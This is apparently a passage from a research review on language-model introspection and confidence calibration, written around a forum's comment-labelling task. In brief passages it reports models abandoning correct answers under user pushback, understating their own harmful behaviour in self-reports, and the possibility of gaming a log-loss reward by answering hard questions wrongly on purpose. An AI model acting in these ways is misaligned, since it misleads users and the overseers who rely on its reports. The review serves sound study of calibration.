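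The key control is to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. Researchers call the extra information that would explain such an advantage "privileged access". To make the comparison fair, some first train the other model on examples of the behaviour it has to predict.

A model can have a real advantage in predicting its own decisions without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, models are better at modelling themselves, but it is doubtful that this involves any explicit awareness of their own processing. A forum that only wants accurate frequencies doesn't need to settle that question.

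### Models trained to predict themselves

The evidence that models can report their own decisions is strongest for models trained to do so. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts. One question gave the start of a list of animals and asked for the second character of the word the model would write next. The model had to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers compared its answer with what it wrote in a separate run.

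Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and fine-tuned other models on equally many examples of that behaviour. These are the accuracies on datasets held out from training:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Prediction by the model itself | Prediction by the other model |
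|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

Another test directly compared the distribution of a model's real answers with that of its predictions about them, sampling each 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. If a model continues a list with "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%, then "a" should make up 70% of its predictions for the second character. On the animal lists, the mean absolute deviation between the two sets of frequencies was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. For a model trained on the other model's behaviour, it was still 21.3. The training examples contained only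 answers at temperature 0, so they gave no information about how often the alternatives appear. Across other properties, the gains were similar for GPT-4o but smaller for Llama.

Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

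These results deserve a good deal of weight here because a class label is also a short answer. However, the models never wrote a probability. The researchers counted the models' predictions as a user would count labels. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models have access to the distribution, but it didn't test whether a written "70%" would reflect it.

The advantage also had limits. Models could not beat the simple baseline when the answer was long, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out its answer and then a property of that answer, which would be feasible for one word but not for a whole review. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their own answers under pressure, such as when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5%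 of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B exam questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to explain how its answer would change without the hint. All the training explanations described the model's behaviour before training. A penalty kept its behaviour close to the original, but some of its answers still changed.

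When the model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had seen only explanations of the old. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The effect persisted when Qwen was trained on explanations of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, even though these agreed with explanations of Qwen on only 53% of examples. However, the share of Qwen's explanations that matched its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

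The researchers then copied internal activations from one question to another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the computation behind a decision can also shape the model's explanation of it. However, the explanations stated whether the answer would change rather than giving a probability.

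*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reaches a less favourable result with a similar task. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how their own behaviour would change if the prompt were different, and also on claims about each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well as the model trained on its own. The two findings can both be right, because a model's explanations may follow its current behaviour and still be no better than those of another model with the same training data.

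### Models without training in self-prediction

Most users ask an ordinary model, and the evidence on ordinary models is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models on four tasks without any fine-tuning and did not let them reason in writing during self-prediction. Models had to predict a particular word of their own answer, predict their verdict on an ethical dilemma, identify which version of a question had produced a given answer, and guess a secret word from clues they had written earlier. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This was an easier comparison than Binder and colleagues used, because the other models had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting.

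The ethical dilemmas look most like a labelling task, since each offers two options. A model reasoned about a dilemma ten times, each time ending with a probability for each option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. In separate runs, the model had to predict, without reasoning, the verdict it would eventually reach. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the averages than the probabilities it wrote when asked for an immediate verdict.

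In this test, the model predicted a number that it would write later, not how often it would choose an option. If it would write "70% for A" after reasoning and then choose A every time, a perfect prediction would be 70%, although its decision distribution would put 100% on A. Asking for a prediction may also have improved the verdict itself. Naphade and colleagues examined attention inside a Qwen model and found that the request spread it more widely over the dilemma. They conjecture that this led to a broader analysis, which would bring the answer closer to a reasoned one even if the model had no access to its own tendencies.

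*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also supports the view that models have some access to their own decision-making. It gave explanations of a model's behaviour to separate predictor models and found that the model's own explanations helped them predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Part of this advantage could come from reading the model's own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any reasoning.

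The largest negative result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The study covered 12 model configurations from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, on topics including flattery, demographic bias and lying under pressure. The flattery evaluation, for example, recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. The study then asked for predictions of these rates.

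| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's report on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's report on "capable AI agents in general", given the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports on themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

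A model's answers about itself also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). In reports based on a description, the predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower when the question named the model instead of AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves, although the uncertainty was too wide to exclude a small gain.

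Such a result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be almost nothing specific to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with the formula

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was only about 0.04 for exam performance but reached about 0.97 for following rules in tasks with tools. Self-reports were poor predictors there too. After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, reports based on the exact items still had a small correlation with the model's own rates, 0.12, so the evidence doesn't exclude access altogether.

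Two earlier studies compared self-reports with quantities inside the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models to judge sentences and predict words, then compared the replies with the probabilities the same models gave to the text. It included garbled text because models mostly agree about ordinary text, so a model would have little advantage in predicting itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in this study, models' judgements on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether a text came from a high or low sampling temperature. The models did no better than chance, and no better when judging themselves than when judging another model.

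Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined the controls in earlier studies that reported introspection. In one of these studies, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before the model had processed them in context, and these classifiers matched or beat the models at predicting the labels. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

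They also revisited a test in which researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether they were altered. Llama 3.1 70B often reported an alteration when there was one and seldom when there was none. But it also reported alterations when the researchers had only added a sentence to the prompt telling it to be obsessed with a topic. Even when given a separate answer option for such prompts, it could not reliably tell the two cases apart. It may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

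Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense needs more than privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own representations, not just use them. They accept that the experiment by Binder and colleagues shows privileged access, but point out that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer. Simulation would be enough for a class probability if it gives the right frequency.

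### Describing a distribution without following it

Models can often describe a distribution accurately while their own choices follow a very different one. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions and tried ten kinds of prompt. Eight asked for one random answer per call, and the answers had an average total variation distance of 0.43 to 0.52 from the target. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, and the distance was 0.03.

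GPT-4o correctly described the odds for one target, the 70–30 choice, although it always returned the likelier answer. An accurate description of its own behaviour would have put that answer at 100%. The researchers asked for the target, whose probabilities were in the prompt, so the 0.03 measures how well the model can report a stated distribution and is not evidence that it can report its own tendencies.

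Hu and colleagues call the difference between stating a probability and following it a knowledge-behaviour gap, and warn that it undermines any system that uses written probabilities as a substitute for sampling. Raising the temperature cannot always close this gap. For some of the targets, GPT-4o's two leading logits differed by more than 14. Turning a difference of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

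Even so, describing a distribution and sampling from it probably draw on some of the same knowledge. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two for distributions of human behaviour. Most general-purpose models described the distributions more accurately than they sampled from them, but models that were good at one task were usually good at the other.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, used biased coins to study the gap between a model's ability to judge samples and its ability to produce them, and proposed a way to reduce it. Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether 100 flips produced by ordinary software could have come from a coin with a stated bias. When it produced the flips itself, one per call, its frequencies were off by an average of 0.20 across 101 biases. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes in the prompt halved the error compared with stating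 only the probability of a 1. Longer written reasoning did not consistently improve results across models.

Their remedy adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Ordinary software flips a fair coin and gives the result to the model, along with the target bias. The model then decides whether to accept the flip, and the process repeats until it accepts one. If p is the target probability of a 1, q is the probability that the software proposes a 1, and M is the larger of p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q), the correct acceptance probabilities are

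p / (Mq) for a 1, and (1 − p) / (M(1 − q)) for a 0

For a target of 0.3 and a fair coin, M is 1.4, so the model should accept every 0 and 43% of the 1s. Among accepted flips, the share of 1s is then 0.214 / 0.714, or 0.30.

This method still relies on the model to make a random choice, but an error in that choice matters less. If the model accepts 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, the share of 1s becomes 0.346 instead of 0.30. An error of 0.10 in the acceptance rate changes the share by less than 0.05 because the model needs no randomness for the 0s. In the experiment, the sum of the errors over all 101 biases fell from 19.81 to 6.08, or from 0.20 to 0.06 per bias. Even perfect sampling would leave an average error of about 0.03, since each frequency came from only 100 flips.

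Part of the improvement came from the wording of the prompt. When the researchers kept the new prompt but removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1, the sum was 11.86. Most of the rest came from the sampling procedure. Xiao and colleagues showed how to make a model's choices follow a stated distribution more closely. This differs from getting the model to state the distribution its choices already follow. A forum that wants labels drawn from a written distribution can draw them more simply with a random number generator.

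### Showing the model its own answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested directly whether models can summarise their own answer distributions. A good summary might state that the answer is most likely Paris but could be Marseille. To score such summaries, they developed a measure called SelfReflect, which works in four steps:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model.
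2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
3. Ask a second model to predict the hidden word, once with the summary in the prompt and once with the 50 answers.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of word probabilities, and average it over many words, answers and questions.

If a summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, it leads to the same predictions and the distance is small. In 94% of test cases, the measure scored a complete summary better than one deliberately made to leave out some possibilities.

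The researchers compared three ways of getting a summary in one pass: using the greedy answer, which mentions no alternatives; asking the model directly for all the possible answers; and asking it to reason about them before summarising. They also sampled 20 answers and gave these to the model to summarise. The scores below are averages over three sets of factual questions, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

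| Model | Greedy answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

No one-pass summary consistently beat the greedy answer across the 16 models in the main comparison. A few small models improved by a point or two, but most of the larger ones did worse. Four models trained to reason before answering showed the same pattern.

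The greedy answer is hard to beat because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so on half of the questions, and on those the greedy answer is a perfect summary. On 36% of questions, the summary it wrote after reasoning listed alternatives that its sampled answers did not support. The model could generate other plausible answers but could not reliably predict which of them it would give.

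Showing the model its samples removed that difficulty by putting the information in the prompt. Any capable model could then have summarised it, so the improvement is not evidence that the model can access its own distribution.

These were open-ended factual questions. A labelling task is easier in one respect, because the prompt lists the alternatives and the model doesn't have to generate them. It still has to predict which plausible labels it would return and how often, and it may well have the same difficulty with that. The same remedy applies and is simpler for labelling, because software can count the sampled labels without a model to summarise them.

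Scoring is also simpler, because a user can measure the total variation distance between the written percentages and the label counts. Kirchhof and colleagues used multiple-choice questions only to check their measure, SelfReflect. They wrote summaries with correct and incorrect percentages themselves, rather than asking models to write them, and confirmed that SelfReflect ranked these types of summary correctly on average.

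A model's ordinary hedging is no better a guide to its decisions than its verbalised probabilities. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how confident a statement sounds with how often the model's repeated answers agree with it. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5.

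### Applying the conditions to class labels

Stability is the easiest condition to meet if the user fixes the prompt, settings and model version. But asking for a probability changes the prompt. If the forum asks for a label and a percentage in the same reply, the percentage may describe a different distribution from the one that produces its usual labels. Fine-tuning a model on its own record can cause a similar mismatch. Blandfort and Pawar found that this training also changed the model's behaviour, so its reports partly described the model as it was before training.

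A model is most plausibly able to access its own label probabilities when it labels a comment immediately. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a report to a short answer because the network computes that answer in a single pass, whereas no single pass contains a rate across many situations. By this reasoning, an immediate label resembles the short answers in the experiment by Binder and colleagues. Access is harder when the model writes out its reasoning before labelling, as the most capable commercial models usually do, because the label's probability is then an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

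There is less evidence that such access affects a written percentage. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which Guo, Ruis and colleagues copied activations, but the reports in those experiments contained no percentages. Other factors do affect the percentage, such as the tendency to understate harmful behaviour and the preference for round numbers. None of these experiments shifted a model's label probabilities and checked whether its written percentage moved by the same amount.

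Training could make a model's stated probabilities reflect its own decisions more closely. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) samples a model's answers to each question and trains the model to write the share that agree with the most common answer. If six of ten answers agree, the target is 0.6. The target therefore comes from the model's own decisions, although the model could still learn to estimate it from the difficulty of the question.

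An ordinary model's written probability is therefore best treated as a judgement about the comment until a test shows otherwise. The forum could run its usual prompt 100 times on each of a few hundred comments, ask the model to predict the counts, and ask another model to predict them after seeing some examples. Because of sampling noise, even perfect predictions would differ from the counts by about three percentage points on average for comments with a probability near 0.8. If both models come close, the forum can use either one's predictions instead of repeated runs, without assuming self-access. If only the labelling model comes close, this is evidence of self-access on this task. Neither result would establish that the percentages are accurate as confidence scores, or that they predict what the model would choose if mistakes had worse consequences.

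## Why comparisons of verbalised, token and sampled estimates disagree

Studies that compare a model's written confidence with its token probabilities, or with the agreement between its sampled answers, have reached opposite conclusions about which works best. Most test the correctness probability. They record each answer, its confidence score and whether it was right, then calculate ECE, AUROC or a similar measure. These results are weak evidence about the decision distribution, because a model can return the same label on nearly every run and still often be wrong.

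### Conflicting results from 2023 to 2025

*Just Ask for Calibration* reported better results for written confidence than for what it calls the model's conditional probability. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.024 with written confidence and 0.078 with conditional probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability from ten sampled answers because many of the models returned no token probabilities. Their result therefore compares verbalised and sampled estimates, although people often cite it against token probabilities. The advantage was mostly in calibration, and the two scores ranked GPT-4's answers about equally well on trivia and science questions.

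Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared one written confidence from GPT-3.5 with the agreement among five answers. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better, raising AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 on average over five datasets and from 0.548 to 0.927 on school arithmetic. But a single call that asked for several guesses had a slightly better average ECE than five samples (0.178 against 0.187), so which method did better depended on the measure. In an extreme case, GPT-4 with one prompt wrote 100% for every arithmetic answer and was right 93.6% of the time, which gives an ECE of only 0.064 even though the score can't identify any of the wrong answers.

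*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token scores matched correctness more often than verbalised confidence did. The models answered factual questions and added "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers converted the average log-probability of each answer's tokens into the same two categories, using the threshold that worked best on a validation set. They counted a match when "certain" went with a right answer or "uncertain" with a wrong one. When they asked ChatGPT to name celebrities' parents, the token score matched correctness for 76.7% of questions and the verbalised label for 62.0%. On the less common reverse questions, which gave the parent's name and asked for a child's, the gap grew from 15 points to 20 (88.2% against 68.0%).

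Much of that lead comes from tuning the threshold. ChatGPT got only 13.2% of the reverse questions right, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have matched correctness 86.8% of the time. The token score's threshold could be set to reflect this base rate, but the written words were not adjusted for it.

A larger comparison found no method that was best throughout. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with four prompt styles and counted how often each method came first. In one count, a small text classifier that the researchers had trained on labelled answers from several models came first most often, with 228 wins. Unadjusted token probabilities won 107 times and written confidence 9 times, but only one of the four prompt styles asked for a written confidence, so that method was unavailable in three quarters of the cases.

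### The same answers scored after different prompts

These studies changed several things at once, including the answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed. They asked five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, requesting a short answer and a probability that it was right. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 answers. They kept each answer's text, written probability and verdict on whether it was right, and changed only the prompt that came before the answer when they measured its token score, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities.

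| Score for the same answers | Average ECE (lower is better) | Average AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the question, with the reply starting "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The written probability has a higher AUROC than the token score after a bare question but a lower one after the original prompt. The token score's average ECE hardly changes, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt moved the ECE gap between the written and token scores by 0.287 in a typical combination, compared with an average gap of 0.304 after the bare question. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

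Whether expected calibration error (ECE) rises or falls depends largely on the model's accuracy. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The higher scores were usually closer to a model's accuracy when it got most questions right, and the lower scores were always closer when it got most of them wrong.

A change of scale can't explain the rise in AUROC, because methods such as temperature scaling don't change the order of the answers. For example, a right answer might score 0.10 and a wrong one 0.15 after the bare question, but 0.85 and 0.70 after the original prompt. Rescaling the first pair would still leave the wrong answer with the higher score. The prompt must have changed the order itself, which improved in all 20 combinations.

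Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while removing the request for a probability from the full prompt made almost no difference (0.759 against 0.757). This is plausibly because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of a two-word answer then partly reflects how likely the model is to answer briefly, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

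Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting any answer that contained it, also changed the ECE gap, by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. Other ways of calculating ECE changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve earlier studies, which used fifteen methods. The studies stated the prompt behind the token or sampled score for only eleven of the methods. Six of these used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Some of the disagreement in the literature may therefore come from differences in the prompts.

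These results come from question answering, mostly with free-text answers. The closest test to labelling gave the models four options and had them reply with a letter. In that test, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method scored higher. The ECE gap moved by less than 0.06 for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. Listing the permitted labels in the prompt therefore probably removes much of the problem, though the particular model is still worth checking. Using a larger model does not seem to help, since the shift was at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

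Written confidence had a different weakness, which appeared when the researchers supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. Correct reference answers received a probability only 0.056 higher than plausible wrong ones. On the trivia questions, replacing one correct wording with another changed the probability by 0.114. This matters to anyone who asks a model how likely another system's label is to be right.

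### Few distinct scores and the accuracy–rejection curve

Merdjanovska and colleagues studied classification on four datasets: film reviews with two sentiment classes, film reviews with five, questions sorted into ten topics, and product listings matched to searches. Models tend to write round numbers, and the effect here was severe. On the two-class film reviews, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were 95%. Rejecting the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because that was the next available threshold.

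Confidence scores with few distinct values also distort a common measure for comparing methods, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The curve shows the accuracy on the remaining items as the user rejects more of the least confident ones, and by convention it ends at an accuracy of 1 when no items remain. The area under it summarises how well a confidence score supports rejection. The analyst has to decide how to draw the curve between thresholds.

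Suppose a model labels ten comments, gets eight right, and gives the same label in all four samples of each comment. Every sampled estimate is then 1, so the user can only keep all ten comments or reject all ten. A curve of accuracy against the share of comments rejected then has only two points, 80% when none are rejected and, by convention, 100% when all are. A straight line between them implies that rejecting half of the comments would raise accuracy to 90%, but no threshold rejects half, and rejecting half at random would leave accuracy at 80% on average. A curve drawn in steps stays at 80% until all the comments are rejected.

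Now suppose token estimates give each of the same ten comments a different score, and the two errors have the second and eighth lowest scores. These scores are mediocre but provide some information.

| Score for the ten comments | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled estimate, always 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Token estimate, ten different values | 0.846 | 0.836 |

With straight lines, the uninformative score wins. The same thing happened in the experiment with Qwen3-32B:

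| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| One written confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Written confidence for the top two labels | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four written confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token estimate | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. It also fell from first to last with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the researchers had no token estimates. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight-line interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, so this interpolation may partly explain some favourable results for sampling.

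Drawing the curve in steps slightly penalises coarse scores, because a user can reach points between two thresholds by rejecting some of the tied items at random. But sampling's low rank does not depend on how the curve is drawn, since agreement among samples also had the lowest AUROC of the five methods. Four samples is very few, though, and more would separate some of the ties.

### Weighting the digits of a written confidence

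When a model writes "95", it also gives probabilities to the digits it did not choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate an average confidence:

c = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and after the model writes 9, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The estimate is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 91, whereas taking the most likely digit at each position gives 95.

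The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The interface reports the units digit's probabilities only after the tens digit that the model wrote. If the model would always have followed an 8 with a 0, the correct average in the example is 89.8 instead of 91. The error is usually small because the tens digit contributes most of the total. The method also assumes each digit is a single token, and a reply of "100" needs separate treatment because the formula covers only two digits.

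The method needs one call and costs 1.7 times as much as a label alone, the same as an ordinary written confidence. Its area under the stepped curve was 0.736, about equal to the 0.734 from averaging four written confidences, which costs 6.8 times as much as a label. It produced between 630 and 2,227 different values per dataset, while ordinary written confidence never produced more than 12. On the film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%.

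Digit weighting mainly helps by allowing finer thresholds. It raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23. Asking for the top two labels did better on both measures (AUROC 0.689, ECE 0.202) and needed no token probabilities. Digit weighting suits open-weight models best, because the strongest commercial models are mostly offered without access to the probabilities it needs.

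### Larger and reasoning models

Written confidence has improved in newer models, especially in those that reason before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy was not the only cause. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.721 against 0.643).

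Multiple-choice tests can raise the AUROC of verbalised confidence, because a model can tell it has made a mistake when its answer isn't among the options. Some ordinary models wrote 95% when the answer they had worked out was listed, but picked the closest option and wrote 85% when it wasn't. A labelling prompt rarely gives such a clue, because every permitted label is a possible answer.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, repeated the contest between written confidence and agreement with three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. For several runs, they averaged the written confidences of the runs that gave the majority answer. They also tested the simple average of this figure and the share of runs that agreed. These are the AUROC values:

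| Subjects | Written, 1 run | Written, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

With equal numbers of runs, written confidence was better on average than agreement between runs. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite with one written confidence from GPT-3.5 and five samples. One reason may be that a single reasoning text already contains several rejected answers, so it shows some of the uncertainty that once appeared only between runs. Agreement still did better on law questions (0.668 against 0.594 with eight runs) and on a small set of competition mathematics problems.

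Combining agreement between runs with written confidence beat using either signal alone, even with two runs for the combination and eight for the single signal. With two runs, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so there are many ties, which the written confidences break. This is probably the most practical finding for a user who sees only text, though the tasks were exam questions and the largest model had 30 billion parameters.

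Reasoning makes the token estimate worse. In classification experiments by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's label-token probability fell from 0.623 without reasoning to 0.529 with it, while that of its written confidence stayed at 0.66. This fits the earlier point that finished reasoning largely determines the label that follows, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on exam questions and found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had better token scores than the base versions. Their score averages the log-probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation, so it measures how predictable the model's wording is, not the probability of a label. The finding therefore does not directly contradict the evidence that post-training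 distorts token probabilities.

In their best method, a second model read each answer and rated how uncertain it sounded. This rating beat both verbalised numbers and token probabilities on calibration and ranking. It worked well with small models partly because the second model gave high uncertainty to replies that ignored the instructions, and many of those replies were wrong.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

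Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and ignores the stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a Brier penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model write an answer and a confidence q, and gives it the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, and its value there is p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the penalty does not work against accuracy.

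*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that log loss would not have this property. With log loss as the penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right scores at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0. The model could therefore raise its score by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly.

In experiments, the new reward improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar effect, with most of the model's errors coming with low confidence after calibration training and its reasoning no less accurate. The paper concludes that the model already had the relevant information and that training changed how it turned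 that information into a written number.

The meaning of a stated confidence depends on whether the model gives it before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to do both. The target before reasoning is how often the model solves the question over a group of attempts, and the target after reasoning is whether this particular answer is right. For a labelling task, the first is the chance that a new run would return a correct label, and the second is the chance that the present label is correct. If two studies collect different kinds, their results could disagree without either being wrong.

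Such training can improve the other estimates too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested its training method, CalibSFT, with a form of digit weighting. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on the kinds of question used in training, and the Brier score fell from 0.312 to 0.228 on other kinds. On those other kinds, CalibSFT also reduced the ECE from 0.305 to 0.182 when written confidences were averaged over agreeing runs. A ranking of methods may therefore hold only for the model version tested.

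### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

If the forum has 1,000 comments with known labels and wants to choose an estimate, it first has to decide which event to predict. For the correctness probability, it scores each estimate against the known labels. For the decision distribution, it scores each estimate against label frequencies from runs that weren't used to produce the sampled estimate. To predict agreement with human annotators, it would need the share of people who chose each label.

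Every estimate must then describe the same label. They can easily describe different ones, because a sampled estimate usually refers to the most common label, a written confidence refers to the label in its own reply, and asking for a confidence can change the label. The forum can take one label per comment from its usual prompt and read that label's token probability under the same prompt. For the sampled estimate, it can count how many further runs return that label. For the written estimate, it can start the reply to a confidence prompt with the label and let the model add only the number. When Kim and Kang gave models back their own answers in this way, average confidence changed by at most 0.022. If an interface doesn't let users start the reply, the label has to go in the question, which may change confidence more.

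The model version, reasoning setting and sampling temperature should also stay the same, unless one of them is being tested. If one method gets 500 of the labelled comments to fit a temperature or a threshold, the others should get the same 500, and the forum should score every method on the remaining comments. It should also compare methods at equal cost, or at least report the number of calls. If it compares one written confidence with five samples, the difference in results may reflect the larger budget as well as the method.

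To score the methods, the forum needs a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside the Brier score, and one rule for handling tied confidences. It also needs an interval for any small difference between two methods, which it can get by resampling the comments many times and recalculating the difference each time. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the method with the higher AUROC appeared to change with the prompt in 13 of the 20 combinations, but the intervals supported only 8 of those reversals.

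## Whether the estimates match disagreement among human annotators

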